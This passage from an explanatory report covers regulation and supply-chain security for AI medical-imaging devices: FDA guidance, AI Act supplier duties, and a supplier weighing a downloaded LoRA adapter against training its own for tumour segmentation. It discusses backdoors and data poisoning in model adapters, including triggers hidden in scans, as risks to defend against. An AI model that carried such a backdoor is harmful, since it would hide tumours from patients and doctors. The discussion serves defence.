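The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no final guidance that covers the whole life of an AI-enabled medical device. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives non-binding recommendations on managing such devices and applying to sell them, but in July 2026 it was still a draft marked "not for implementation". The FDA lists the final version on its B-list of planned guidance, which has lower priority than its A-list.

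The draft includes an example model card, which is a short description of a model for its users. A buyer can learn about a model from its card, but, as with a component list, the card is not proof that its contents are true.

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to its AI software and the FDA reviews them in advance. A supplier that expects to retrain its adapter every year could include the retraining in such a plan. Every round of training gives someone another chance to introduce poisoned data, so the supplier would need to repeat its checks on images and masks each time.

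### Who is responsible for a third party's model

A company that sells a medical device under its own name is generally responsible for the whole device, including any model it downloaded. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to manufacturers that sell an AI system with their product under their own name. The FDA's recommendations likewise cover applications submitted by the company selling the device, not by the person who uploaded an adapter.

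Article 25 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with outside suppliers of its components, setting out the information and technical access they will provide. It exempts people who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking the written-agreement rule.

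A supplier that builds a device on a third party's open-source adapter may therefore be fully responsible for the device without any right to know how the third party trained the adapter.

### A hospital supplier's choice

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a tool that outlines liver tumours in CT scans. It can download a LoRA that someone else trained for SAM 3, or train one itself from Meta's official weights. The table follows the seven hand-overs described earlier and assumes that a company training its own LoRA uses scans from a partner hospital and employs doctors to label them.

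| Hand-over | Downloaded LoRA | Company's own LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Compare with Meta's hash | The same |
| Training images | Inspect them if the publisher releases them | Inspect all of them |
| Annotation | Inspect a sample of masks if available | Have a second doctor check every mask |
| Fine-tuning | Test accuracy and try likely triggers | Control staff access, keep records and repeat the training |
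| Hub or mirror | Verify and pin both the base and the LoRA | Verify and pin the base |
| Loading code | Review it and block custom code | The same, plus the training code |
| Use | Restrict who can alter scans | The same |

If the company trains its own LoRA, it does not rely on an outside fine-tuner or run the risk that someone replaces the LoRA on a hub. It also avoids relying on unknown data collectors and annotators, unless it adds public data. It still has to trust Meta, the partner hospital, its own employees and the software's developers.

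Labelling adds the most work. If each scan has 40 slices that show a tumour, and doctors take 4.27 minutes per image, as in the COSMOS experiment, labelling ten scans takes 10 × 40 × 4.27 = 1,708 minutes, or about 28 hours. Ten scans were enough for useful models of whole organs, but tumours vary more. The experiment on brain tumours used scans of 85 patients, which would take about 242 hours to label, or six weeks of full-time work. Training might take only a few hours on one processor, though the company would probably need several attempts to find good settings.

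Downloading avoids most of this work, but the company still needs independently labelled scans to test either LoRA, and someone has to check the hashes, signatures and code. The company also has to document the device for regulators, which may be impossible if the publisher will not describe the training data.

The main remaining risk with the downloaded LoRA is a backdoor that the publisher planted or unknowingly acquired from poisoned data. A valid signature does not reduce this risk, although a known publisher has more to lose if caught. To activate the backdoor, the attacker would still need a trigger in the hospital's scans.

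If the company trains its own LoRA, it still faces the risk of a tampered base model, a dishonest employee or a poisoned scan from the partner hospital. An attacker could also use Meta's public weights to design adversarial images against either version.

Accuracy can matter more than any of these risks. Suppose the tool processes 10,000 scans with tumours a year, and the company's own LoRA misses one more tumour per 100 than the downloaded one, or 100 more a year. If the downloaded LoRA had a 1% chance of containing a backdoor that hid 100 tumours a year, the backdoor would cause one miss a year on average. These figures are invented, and a doctor might catch many of the errors in both cases, but the example shows why a company should not choose a much worse model only because it knows where the model came from.

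For a single type of tumour, a company with good labelled scans should usually train its own LoRA, since the work is manageable and the accuracy may be similar to that of someone else's. A company without such scans would do better with a publisher that will digitally sign the files, agree to a contract and let the company inspect the training data. An anonymous LoRA might be suitable for research, but would be hard to justify in a medical product.

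### The burden on small laboratories and open research

Provenance controls and legal duties could discourage the people who make many of the customised models. A university group that publishes an adapter with a paper may have no security staff, no budget for audits and no permission to describe its patients' scans in detail. If hospitals accept only fully documented models, they may have to choose from those of a few large companies, even when a small group has the best model for a rare disease.

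Medical device companies also object to the burden. MedTech Europe argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the EU should have put its AI requirements into the existing medical device rules, so that manufacturers would follow a single procedure. The EU acknowledges in the Omnibus that delayed standards and unfinished national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The simplest controls place little burden on small laboratories. Publishing a hash takes almost no effort, the OpenSSF tool can sign a model with one command, and neither reveals patient data. Under the exemption in Article 25, a group that releases an open-source adapter does not normally owe every commercial user a written agreement. The more expensive work falls on the company that sells the device, which earns money from it and knows how hospitals will use it. The Omnibus also extends a simplified form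 of quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones.

This reply is weaker for training records. A company that needs to know where the scans came from will ask the laboratory, even if the law doesn't require an answer. Laboratories that cannot answer will lose users to those that can. An independent auditor could inspect confidential scans without publishing them. It would be reasonable for the company to pay for the audit, because the laboratory may earn nothing from the sale.
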